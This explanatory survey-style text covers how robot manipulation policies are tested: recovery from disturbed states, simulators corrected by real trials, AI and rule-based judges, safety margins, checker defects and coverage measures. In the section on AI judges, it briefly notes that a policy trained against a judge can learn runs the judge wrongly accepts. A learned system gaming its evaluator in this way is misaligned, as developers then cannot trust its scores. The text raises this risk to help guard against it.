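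Suppose a policy always succeeds unless something disturbs a run, and recovers from half of the disturbances. If something goes wrong in 2% of laboratory runs, the policy fails in 1% of them. In a home where people and pets disturb 20% of runs, it would fail in 10%. In general,

failure rate = share of runs disturbed × (1 − recovery rate)

A 200-run laboratory test would contain about four disturbed runs, far too few to estimate the recovery rate. Testers can get a better estimate by starting runs in disturbed states on purpose.

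*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies from unseen starting states in simulation. Li and colleagues collected runs that had gone wrong and marked the point after which each run never got back on course. To test a policy, a program resets the simulator, replays the recorded actions up to that point and hands control to the policy, with the original instruction and the full step limit. Li and colleagues accepted a replay only if the gripper and the objects ended up within 2 millimetres of their recorded positions.

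On LIBERO, all six policies succeeded in at least 85% of runs from standard starting states. π0.5 did best from the disturbed states, succeeding in 64.4% of runs. The ranking also changed, as UnifoLM did best from standard starts, at 98.8%, but succeeded in only 48.0% of runs from the disturbed states. A developer who replaced π0.5 with UnifoLM because of the standard test would gain 4.7 percentage points on that test but lose 16.4 points on the disturbed states (95% interval 9 to 24).

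These recovery rates don't estimate how often a policy would recover in real use, because Li and colleagues kept only states from which four reference policies had recovered in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. This excluded trivial and hopeless mistakes. Of the 200 LIBERO test cases, 127 came from runs in which a program had added random noise to the robot's actions. Only 42 came from mistakes that policies made on their own, and a different policy, Cosmos Policy, had the highest recovery rate on those, at 70.5%. Most of the states were still recoverable, since a person who took over the simulated arm completed the task in 82% of the 50 cases tried.

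RoboRecover also shows how a test built from old failures can favour a candidate. On a second simulated benchmark, for two-armed robots, policies recovered in only 15 to 20% of runs from states produced by their own failed runs, while the best of the other policies recovered in 58 to 70% of runs from the same states. Some of this gap comes from how the states were selected, since each was included only because one particular policy had failed there. If a developer tests a candidate only on states where the current policy failed, the candidate will probably look better even if it makes just as many mistakes. The test should also include states from the candidate's failures.

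### Changes in the middle of a run

Runs can also go wrong because someone moves the basket while the arm is reaching for it, or bumps the camera. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such events with 8,000 pairs of simulated runs.

Both runs in a pair start from the same state and take the same actions until the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of the target. One run then continues undisturbed. In the other, one thing changes and stays changed, such as the target's position, the camera's view or the lighting.

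Pairing each changed run with an unchanged one helps a tester tell whether the change caused a failure or the policy would have failed anyway. MolmoAct2, the best of 14 policies, completed 80.3% of the unchanged runs and 66.9% of the changed ones, a loss of 13.4 points. Only the unchanged run succeeded in 1,336 of its pairs, and only the changed run succeeded in 264. Across all 14 policies, the change lowered success by 11.0 to 25.7 points. Of the runs that succeeded without the change, 20.8 to 56.1% failed with it. SmolVLA lost the fewest points but the largest share of its successes, because it completed only 26.1% of the unchanged runs. Moving the target was the most damaging change for 11 of the policies.

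A test that makes the same change before the run starts can miss failures that occur when the change comes partway through. Zhang and colleagues shifted the camera either at the start or partway through, and three policies did somewhat better with the later shift, probably because they had already made progress under the familiar view. Yet in 84 cases a policy succeeded both without the shift and with the shift from the start, but failed when the shift came partway through.

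*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also found that a policy can succeed more or less often when a change happens during a run rather than before it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the object that receives the item had moved before the run and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change came before the run and in 60.8% when it came during the run.

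These comparisons mix two effects, because a change at the start alters both the robot's whole path and what it sees later. Pakdamansavoji separates them using CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. Each case has three runs that are identical until one of the instructions begins. The first run continues unchanged, the second has the change from the moment the instruction begins, and the third has it introduced while the arm is moving. Comparing the first two runs measures how much the changed world reduces performance, and comparing the last two measures the effect of timing.

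Pakdamansavoji finalized the hypotheses using other cases, then ran each of ten policies on 1,526 held-out cases. A change during the motion lowered success on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 points. Changes to what the robot sees lowered success by 5.4 points less when they came during the motion than when they were present from the start of the instruction. For physical changes, such as a moved block, timing had no detectable effect.

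Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next instruction with the change still in place than without it. A test that stops at the first success would not detect this drop.

### Tests harsher than real use

How far success drops depends on how severe the change is. A low score after someone swaps the objects on the table or shakes the arm at random may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work, where neither is likely to happen. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) altered the hardware set-up, for example by turning a camera, at five levels of severity. Average success across eight policies was 93.2% without a change, 91.4% at the mildest level and 50.9% at the harshest. In Zhang and colleagues' camera test, the X-VLA policy's success fell from 68.2% to 1.3% when the shift was present from the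 start, but only to 36.0% when the shift was a quarter as strong.

Checks by people answer only part of the objection, because a situation that is possible may still be very rare. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reviewed every altered task six times to make sure that a robot could still complete it, and an audit of 400 CALVIN-MAX cases found none that was impossible.

To estimate success in use, a developer has to weight each result by how often the condition will occur:

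success in use = Σ (share of runs under condition k × success rate under condition k)

Suppose 90% of a robot's runs resemble the standard LIBERO tasks and 10% have a camera shift like those in LIBERO-Plus. ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on the standard tasks and 65.7% with camera shifts, so it would succeed in 0.9 × 96.75 + 0.1 × 65.7 ≈ 94% of this robot's runs. That is lower than its standard score but higher than its LIBERO-Plus total of 80.0%.

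Harsh tests are still useful when nobody knows these shares. If a candidate matches the current policy from standard starts but does much worse than it after a small camera shift, the developer has found a regression and can retrain the candidate or mount the camera more firmly.

The tester has to record harm separately, because the benchmark scores above measure only task completion. If an arm keeps reaching after a camera shift and hits someone's hand, the injury may matter even if such shifts are rare. Logs from the current policy can help estimate how often the camera moves or the light changes, but they omit disturbances that the sensors don't register.

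## Simulators and automatic judges in place of real trials

Each real trial needs an operator to lay out and reset the objects, and a person to decide whether the run succeeded or did harm. Developers who want thousands of runs replace the real world with a simulated one and the person with an automatic judge. The 30,000 clean runs that would take one operator about six months then need only computing time. But a simulated arm may succeed where the real one would fail, and the judge may give the wrong verdict, and running more trials doesn't reduce either error.

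### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

A physics simulator, such as the one behind LIBERO, calculates how objects move from their shapes, weights and friction. These values are never exactly right, and the simulated pictures differ from real ones in light and texture. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the resulting error on a small number of real trials and subtract it from the simulated result. For the ball-picking arm, their method might go as follows:

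1. Draw 1,000 layouts from the range expected in use, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy once in every simulated copy. Suppose it succeeds in 700, or 70%.
3. Pick 100 of the 1,000 layouts at random, rebuild them on the real table and run the real arm. Suppose it succeeds in 60, while the simulated arm succeeded in 72 of the same 100.
4. Average the differences between real and simulated results, which gives (60 − 72)/100, or −12 points.
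5. Add this correction to the simulated success rate. The estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

If fᵢ is the simulated score for layout i, yᵢ the real score, M the number of layouts and n the number of real trials, the estimate is

(1/M) · Σ (all M layouts) fᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (n real layouts) (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because the simulated scores in the two sums cancel out on average. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the 100 pairs both arms succeeded 58 times, only the simulated arm 14 times and only the real arm twice. The standard error is then about 3.9 percentage points, versus 4.9 from the 100 real trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 155 real trials.

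Badithela and colleagues calculate the confidence interval by betting, much as N-SCORE does when it compares two policies. For every possible average score, the program bets that the true average is higher or lower, and it rules that score out once the winnings reach a threshold. The remaining scores form the interval. It is valid for any number of trials, as long as the layouts are independent draws from the distribution the developer cares about and the tester chooses at random which ones to rebuild for real trials. Rebuilding only the layouts that are easy to set up would break the second condition.

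Tests of the method used a real arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The simulation used 3D models of these objects, each made from a single photograph, along with simulated objects from public libraries. The two policies were a Diffusion Policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0 with further training on seven objects. Each calculation used 60 pairs of real and simulated scores, with partial credit for incomplete runs.

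| | Diffusion Policy | π0, four placements | π0, three easier placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do, a general rule that the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also gives. This rule explains the last column. With the easier placements, π0 nearly always succeeded, so the real scores hardly varied and the simulator's errors added more noise than its runs removed.

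The experiment met the validity condition only approximately, because the library objects did not come from the same pool as the real ones. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. With four placements, the combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real average was 0.83. The correction cannot remove this error, because there were no real trials with the library objects.

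A simulator does little to reduce the number of real trials needed to rule out rare accidents. Suppose the arm does no harm in 100 real trials and a million simulated ones. The simulator may still lack whatever causes real accidents, such as a cable that catches on the gripper. If the 100 real trials all agree with their simulated counterparts, that rules out such accidents only above a rate of about 3%, the same bound the real trials give on their own.

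The correction also applies to only one policy. A simulator that overrates the current policy by 12 points might overrate the candidate by 3, for example because the candidate grips more firmly and depends less on the simulated friction. A developer comparing the two therefore needs real trials of both, and new ones after each update. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the approach to intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops, so the tester could end the real trials early if the result is clear. The paper's examples use synthetic data.

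### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulation of a new scene takes a lot of work, and liquids and soft objects are hard to simulate well. A learned video simulator avoids both problems. It is a video-generating model, trained further on robot recordings, that predicts what the cameras will show if the robot makes certain movements. The policy proposes its next movements from the generated images, and the model generates the images that follow, so the policy runs in a closed loop without a physical arm.

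*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, compares such a simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The team ran eight versions of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use it to choose between versions but not to check whether a version meets a required success rate.

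The team also edited the starting pictures to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 and a rank error of 0.06. To calculate the rank error, the team compared each condition with those the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest difference in real success rate, or zero if there were none. They then averaged these values over all the conditions, so a perfect ranking would score 0. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were hard to tell apart.

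Video simulators also let a developer look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The policy did the same things when the team recreated the scenes with real props. These examples show that a video simulator can find real hazards, but they don't show how many it misses. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble with contact between small objects, which is how many accidents begin.

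Other learned simulators have matched real results closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its results for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials at several institutions. Recreating the benchmark took 100 hours on one graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on 90 matched real sessions, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.4 points on average.

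Not every simulator does this well. *BWM* (2026) lists six that ran the same five versions of π0.5, and their correlations with a physics simulator ranged from 0.48 to 0.99. The simulator in *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as LIBERO's physics simulator, with an average error of 2.8 points. An ordinary video model trained further on the same tasks underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the opposite error for weak policies, in which a video model shows the task completed after a failed grasp. According to a line fitted to such a model's results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. Both errors understate how much a strong candidate improves on a weak current policy.

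*PrimeSim*'s eight policies were also easy to rank because their success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. The simulator is therefore least reliable for a candidate that behaves differently from all earlier versions, which is also when a developer most needs the test.

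### Cheap judges and credible judges

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging what a robot did. It compares them on *availability*, meaning how early and often a method can give a verdict and how few resources it needs, and *credibility*, meaning how much we can infer about the task from a high score.

| Who or what judges | Availability | Main weakness |
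|---|---|---|
| People | Slow and costly | They can be inconsistent |
| Written rules | Cheap once positions and contacts are known | A rule may not match the task |
| Trained AI models | Cheap, and able to score every moment | They make mistakes on unfamiliar material |
| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Almost free | A policy may be confident while failing |

Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. Written rules fit this pattern least well. In a physics simulator, the program has the position of every object, so a correct rule is both easy to run and credible, though writing one is difficult. On a real robot, the positions have to come from cameras and other sensors, which adds another source of error.

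### Turning a safety rule into a margin

Many safety rules concern the whole run, so a judge that is given only the final state can't check them. If the arm comes too close to a person and then moves away, the final state looks fine. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, with terms such as *always*, *eventually* and *until*. A program uses the rule to calculate a margin for the whole sequence, which *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) defines as positive if the sequence satisfies the rule and negative if the sequence breaks it.

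Suppose the rule is that the arm must always stay at least 0.5 metres from any person. If dₜ is the distance at time t, the margin is

margin = min over t of (dₜ − 0.5)

Here is a short run, with one measurement a second:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Distance − 0.5 (m) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

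The margin is −0.08, so the arm broke the rule by 8 centimetres. The average distance, 0.63 metres, would have hidden this.

To combine conditions, the program takes the smaller margin for "and" and the larger one for "or". For *eventually*, it takes the largest margin over time instead of the smallest. Suppose the rule allows the arm to come closer than 0.5 metres if it moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second. Distance and speed have different units, so the program can divide each margin by its threshold, as *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) does for a robot arm working beside a person. If the arm moves at a constant 0.2 metres per second, its speed margin is (0.25 − 0.2)/0.25 = 0.2. The distance margins are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.16 and 0.2. The larger of the two margins at each moment is then 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The smallest of these is 0.2, so the same run satisfies the new rule.

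Margins also show near misses, which a count of violations omits. Two policies may both complete 200 runs without breaking the half-metre rule, but if one usually stays 20 centimetres clear of the limit and the other only 3 centimetres, the second leaves less room for a person who moves unexpectedly.

A positive margin is reliable only if the measurements behind it are accurate. At 30 frames a second, an arm and a hand approaching at a combined 1.5 metres per second can come up to 2.5 centimetres closer between two frames and move apart again. Sensor readings of distance also contain errors. Wan and colleagues describe a correction called conformal prediction. A developer measures the errors on held-out runs with known distances, then uses a high percentile of them, such as the 95th, as an allowance. If 95% of held-out runs had errors below 6 centimetres, a measured margin of 5 centimetres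 would not be enough to call a run safe. The method works only if later runs resemble the held-out ones.

Some rules need a yes-or-no answer instead of a margin. One rule in *SafeManip* forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean items until it has been sanitised. A small program steps through the run and tracks whether the robot is contaminated. After a violation, the program waits until the robot is back in a safe condition, then resumes checking, so it can count repeated violations. Peng and colleagues use similar programs but don't count a violation that occurs before the policy has touched anything, since it reflects how the scene was set up. When they repeated tasks on a real arm, the safety results agreed only partly with those from simulation.

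### Errors in written success checkers

Simulated benchmarks usually use a short handwritten program, called a checker, to determine whether a policy succeeded. Benchmark developers may test the checker on expert demonstrations, but a learned policy can stop halfway or finish the task in another way. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 142 tasks from the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo to find checkers that give wrong verdicts in such cases.

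An AI agent read each task's instruction and the checker's code, and proposed situations that the checker might misjudge. It created these situations in the simulator and ran the original checker on them. A separate AI reviewer looked at pictures of the results without seeing the code. Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict, and after the review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was real. The true number may be higher, because the agent tested only the situations it proposed.

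Forty of the defects were *phantom successes*, where the checker accepted a run that did not follow the instruction. One task was to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker recorded success while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand, because the gripper had received the command to open. The other 21 defects were *silent failures*, where the checker rejected a run that followed the instruction. For example, it rejected a run that correctly placed a stapler on a mat because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction did not mention its angle.

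Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same runs of released policies. This changed the verdict in up to 9.1% of a policy's runs. Success rates fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points for most policies on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa365, and rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points on RoboDojo. The policies' rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

The unchanged rankings are reassuring for comparing very different policies, but less so for deciding whether to release a new version. On RoboDojo, Rex-M1's lead over the second-placed policy, VPP, shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. The effect on single tasks was much larger. On a bell-pressing task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because the gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. If two versions of a policy differed mainly in whether they touched the bell, the original checker would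 have missed the improvement.

The audit covered success checks, but safety rules can have the same defects. A rule that uses a robot's commanded speed instead of its actual speed could miss a collision, just as the mouse checker missed the closed gripper. Developers can test a safety rule on runs they know are unsafe and on safe runs that differ from the demonstrations.

### AI models as judges

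Nobody can write a rule for every task, and a generated video doesn't provide the exact positions that a rule needs. Developers therefore often use an AI model to judge from the video whether the run succeeded. *RoboWorld* uses GPT-4o, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* uses GPT-5. Their accuracy depends on the material being judged. Deng and colleagues' judge was nearly always right on simulated tasks, but Song and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best AI judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge identifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

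Suppose a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate is

0.77 · p + 0.23 · (1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.54 · p

Policies that succeed in 80% and 90% of runs would then score about 66% and 72%, so the measured difference is only about half the real one. The result is much worse for rare harm. If 1% of runs are harmful and the judge is right 77% of the time on both harmful and harmless runs, it flags about 24% of all runs as harmful, and only 1 in 31 of the flagged runs is actually harmful.

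A developer can correct the average by having people judge a random sample of the runs. The calculation is the same as for simulated and real trials, except that the AI's verdicts replace the simulated scores and the people's verdicts replace the real ones. The sample must come from the same kind of run as the test. Wan and colleagues cite a judge whose accuracy was eight points lower on generated videos than on recordings of the same tasks, a difference the original study attributes to flaws in the generated videos.

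A policy trained to get high scores from a judge may learn to produce runs that the judge wrongly accepts, and a test that uses the same judge will accept them too. Wan and colleagues therefore propose that a panel of judges not used in training also score the policy before and after training. If the training judge's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 12, the panel confirms 60% of the gain. Studies of language models have measured how scores and real quality diverge in this way, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent measurement for robots.

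## Measuring which states a test set covers

Test results apply only to the kinds of situations the test included, whether the policy ran on a real arm or in a simulator. If every test of the ball-picking arm puts the green ball on the left half of the table, the results give no evidence about the right half. Developers use coverage measures to find such gaps and estimate how much they matter.

### How an untested region affects the failure bound

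Suppose the developer tests the arm only in daylight, but 5% of its runs in use will take place in the evening under a single lamp. About 600 clean daytime runs put the daytime failure rate below 0.5%. The policy could still fail in every evening run without changing any of these results, so the bound for all use is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.5%

More generally, the developer divides the possible situations into regions. If region k makes up a share wₖ of use and tests bound its failure rate at uₖ, then

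failure rate in use ≤ Σ (tested regions) wₖ · uₖ + share of use in untested regions

This bound stays above 5% no matter how many more daytime runs the developer adds. But just 59 evening runs without a failure would bound the evening failure rate at 5% and lower the overall bound to about 0.7%. (Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.) The developer could also keep the arm switched off in the evening, so that the policy is never used in that region.

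The 5.5% figure is probably far too pessimistic, because few policies that work by day would fail every time under a lamp. But the daytime tests can't show how often this policy would fail under one. If a fault appears only with a rare trigger, tests that lack the trigger won't reveal it, however many runs they contain.

A tester who can draw starting states from the deployment distribution doesn't need regions, because about 5% of the test runs would take place in the evening and the zero-failure bound would cover them too. Regions are useful when the tests have a different mix of situations from the robot's real work, as they usually do.

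### Estimating the share of unseen situations

A developer can list the situations that occur in use by going through the current policy's logs, but some situations will not have come up yet. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which is also credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future runs that will fall outside the list. It needs only the number of regions seen exactly once, f₁, and the number of runs, n:

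unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

If 12 regions occur exactly once in 400 logged runs, about 12/400 = 3% of future runs will fall in regions that the log doesn't contain. If the developer tests every region in the log and bounds its failure rate at 0.5%, the bound on the overall failure rate is about 3.5%.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain in *Just Wing It* why the estimate works. For 12 of the 400 runs in the log, the run's region occurs in none of the other 399. Each of those 12 would have been the first from its region even if it had come last, so the next run should have about a 3% chance of being from a region not yet in the log.

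The estimate can be far off when there are few runs. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. With 400 runs, that means a typical error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3% estimate. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 6,100 runs. A developer can also check the list against new logs. If 6 of 200 new runs fall outside the list, the exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 6% on the unseen share.

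Both methods require independent runs, so the developer has to count runs rather than frames. Pananjady and colleagues show how badly the estimate can fail otherwise, using a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random one. If there are far more states than samples, unseen states can hold at least three quarters of the probability while the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero, because the process stays in each state for many steps and hardly any state appears exactly once. A robot's camera frames have the same problem, since a ball lying in an unusual place appears in hundreds of frames of one run. Pananjady and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out each sample and those near it in the sequence.

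Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, proposes using the estimate to decide when to stop testing a program. The paper treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as an animal caught in a forest. Böhme argues that if no test has caused an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will, because a first error would count as a new species. For a robot, this bound is often looser than necessary. If the candidate itself completed 400 runs drawn from the deployment distribution without a failure, the zero-failure bound would be 0.75%, not 3%. To fail more often than that, the candidate would have to fail mainly in regions that happened not to come up. But if the developer builds tests from a list, the tests leave out every unlisted region by design, and the full 3% has to be added.

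### When deployment differs from the logs

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the logged ones. If they don't, the possible extra error is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of situations. If the distance is d, then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate under the old distribution + d

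and the unseen share can grow by d at most. For example, the arm might move to a home where a cat sits on the table in 10% of runs, while everything else stays in the same proportions. If the logs contain no cats, d is 10%, and the unseen share could be as high as 13% instead of 3%. The old logs can't reveal this, so the developer needs at least some recordings from the new home.

### How finely to divide the situations

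The unseen share also depends on how the developer defines a region. "Evening" might be one region, or it might be fifty that differ in the position of the lamp and the ball. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured this effect on recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Dividing the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, so more of the states had few examples. In another dataset, divided still more finely, about 95% of the recordings belonged to states with fewer than five examples.

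They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis and take the agreement as evidence of a general pattern, but this evidence is weak because a coarser division would have lowered either figure. Their formula for accuracy is more useful. Like the failure bound, it splits total accuracy into a well-supported part and a "blind" part, each weighted by its share of use.

Coarse regions make coverage look better but hide differences within a region. A developer who counts a region as covered after one success assumes that the policy would also succeed elsewhere in it. This assumption is risky for software. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who explains that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, while a program's behaviour can change abruptly. A robot policy's behaviour can change in either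 way. Moving the ball by a millimetre usually changes the arm's path very little, but it may make the arm pass a glass on the other side.

### The main coverage measures

The simplest measure is *grid coverage*, which divides each variable, such as a joint angle, into bins and counts the share of all bin combinations, or cells, that occur in the tests. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. An arm with seven joints and ten bins per joint has 10⁷ (10 million) cells. At two minutes per trial, running one trial from each cell would take about 38 years of continuous testing.

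*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports grid coverage for a simulated car at three resolutions. The tests covered 8.0% of the cells with five bins per variable, 3.4% with ten and about 0.01% with a hundred. A coverage figure therefore means little without the number of bins per variable.

*Pairwise coverage* counts only combinations of two variables at a time. Seven joints form 21 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, so there are 2,100 cells. Each pose fills 21 cells, and about 120 well-chosen poses can fill them all. Those poses fill about 0.001% of the full grid. They also cover at most 120 of the 1,000 combinations for any three joints, so they would probably miss a fault that occurs only when three joints are at particular angles.

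In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) used pairwise coverage to test how robots respond to instructions. They combined actions, objects and destinations from a simulated kitchen into 234 instructions, then selected 90 that together still contained every action–object, action–destination and object–destination pair. Three of the 90 were standard benchmark tasks. A language model classified 24 of the 87 new ones as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and a human reviewer agreed in 74 cases.

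All four policies had completed all ten benchmark tasks, but none completed any of the 24 feasible new instructions. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or attempted a task from its training. In 13 runs it also created hazards that the instructions hadn't called for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on. None of this appeared in the benchmark, which covered only ten instructions. But the policies failed so completely that a random selection of new instructions would have revealed the failures too, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing instructions by pairs works better.

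*State-action coverage* counts combinations of a state and the action the robot takes in it. Two policies may visit the same states but act differently there, so estimating a candidate policy's performance from old logs requires examples of its actions as well as its states. Full coverage would be a bad goal for trials on a real arm, because it would require pushing the gripper into a glass from every direction.

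*Neuron coverage*, in its simplest form, is the share of neurons in the policy's neural network whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from software testing, where developers measure how many lines or branches of a program their tests execute.

| Measure | What it counts | Size for seven joints with ten bins each |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Combinations of all joint angles | 10 million |
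| Pairwise | Combinations of two joint angles | 2,100 |
| State-action | Grid cells combined with actions (each joint moves forward, moves back or stays still) | About 22 billion |
| Neuron | Neurons that have been active | Depends on the network |

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on neuron coverage and related measures. The main argument for neuron coverage is that a program can calculate it without anyone defining regions, and can search for inputs that raise it in the hope of exposing errors. This assumes that a test which exercises more of the network is more likely to find errors, but Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage of a network's internal structure and the goals of testing as an open problem.

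Neuron coverage may not show which states a test set covers. Code coverage identifies lines that no test has checked, but a neuron can contribute to many behaviours, and activating it once tests only one of them. A few hundred pictures of a tidy table could activate nearly every neuron even if no picture showed a glass. Neuron coverage scores for two policies are also hard to compare if their networks differ.

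### Why sequences are harder to cover

A test set that covers every state still leaves most sequences untested. If the table is divided into 100 squares, the gripper can cover them all by visiting each one once. But at each step it can stay where it is or move to one of up to eight neighbouring squares, so there are up to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ten-step paths from a single starting square.

Whether a run is safe can depend on the order of events, as with the rule against touching clean items after raw food. Coverage measured on a grid of positions is the same whichever the robot touches first. The developer could add a variable for whether the gripper is contaminated, but only after thinking of that hazard.

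Some studies report *trajectory coverage*, which *FATE-VLA* (2026) defines as how much of the table the target object's positions cover. This definition doesn't account for the order of states. The paper also calculates the measure for failed runs alone, which helps to show whether the failures are spread across the table or concentrated in one corner.

A testing program called MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, does score whole sequences. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, give its formula for a sequence of M states, s₀ to s_M−1:

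familiarity = p(s₀) · Π (t = 0 to M − 2) p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

A statistical model of the earlier tests gives p. The first term measures how common the starting state is, and each ratio measures how common the next step is from the current state. A low value means the sequence is unlike those already tested.

The values of p are probability densities, which can be greater than 1, so a long product can become enormous or shrink almost to zero. Over 400 steps, the product would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ if every ratio were 1.1, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ if every ratio were 0.9. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most scores were close to either zero or infinity, so the scores gave only a coarse ranking of sequences. The formula also considers only neighbouring states, so a sequence made of familiar steps in a new order can be scored as familiar.

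### Searching for failures

A developer who mainly wants to find failures can search for them. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe *search-based testing* as using the results of earlier tests to guide the choice of new ones. For a spacecraft that has to land itself, the search might try different heights and fuel levels until it finds starting conditions that lead to a crash. *Fuzzing* is a common form of this, in which a program makes many small random changes to its test inputs. MDPFuzz works as follows:

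1. Draw random starting states and run the policy from each.
2. Run it again from a slightly altered copy of each state, and record how much the total reward changes. (The reward is the score that the policy was trained to maximise.)
3. Pick a starting state, favouring those where the reward changed most, and alter it slightly.
4. Run the policy from the altered state and save the state if the run fails.
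5. If the run doesn't fail, keep the altered state for further changes when its reward is lower than before or its sequence is unfamiliar.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the time runs out.

A search can also target a particular hazard. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which an action can have several outcomes. Their program estimates how far each possible outcome is from an unsafe state and follows the outcomes that bring the run closer to one. This method found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random.

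Jain and colleagues then check whether the policy could have avoided the harm. A crash is weak evidence of a fault in the driving policy if an object would have flown into the car whatever the driver did, but a policy that accelerates towards a wall has a bug. Their program finds the decision responsible by working backwards through the run to the last state from which another policy could still have guaranteed safety. These experiments used planning problems with known rules, where a program can calculate what alternatives would have done, which is much harder for a robot with cameras in a real kitchen.

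### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

*VLAMotor* (2026) reports that robot policies failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests (92%) that its search produced. The search looks for situations in which the policies fail, so 92% isn't an estimate of how often they fail in use.

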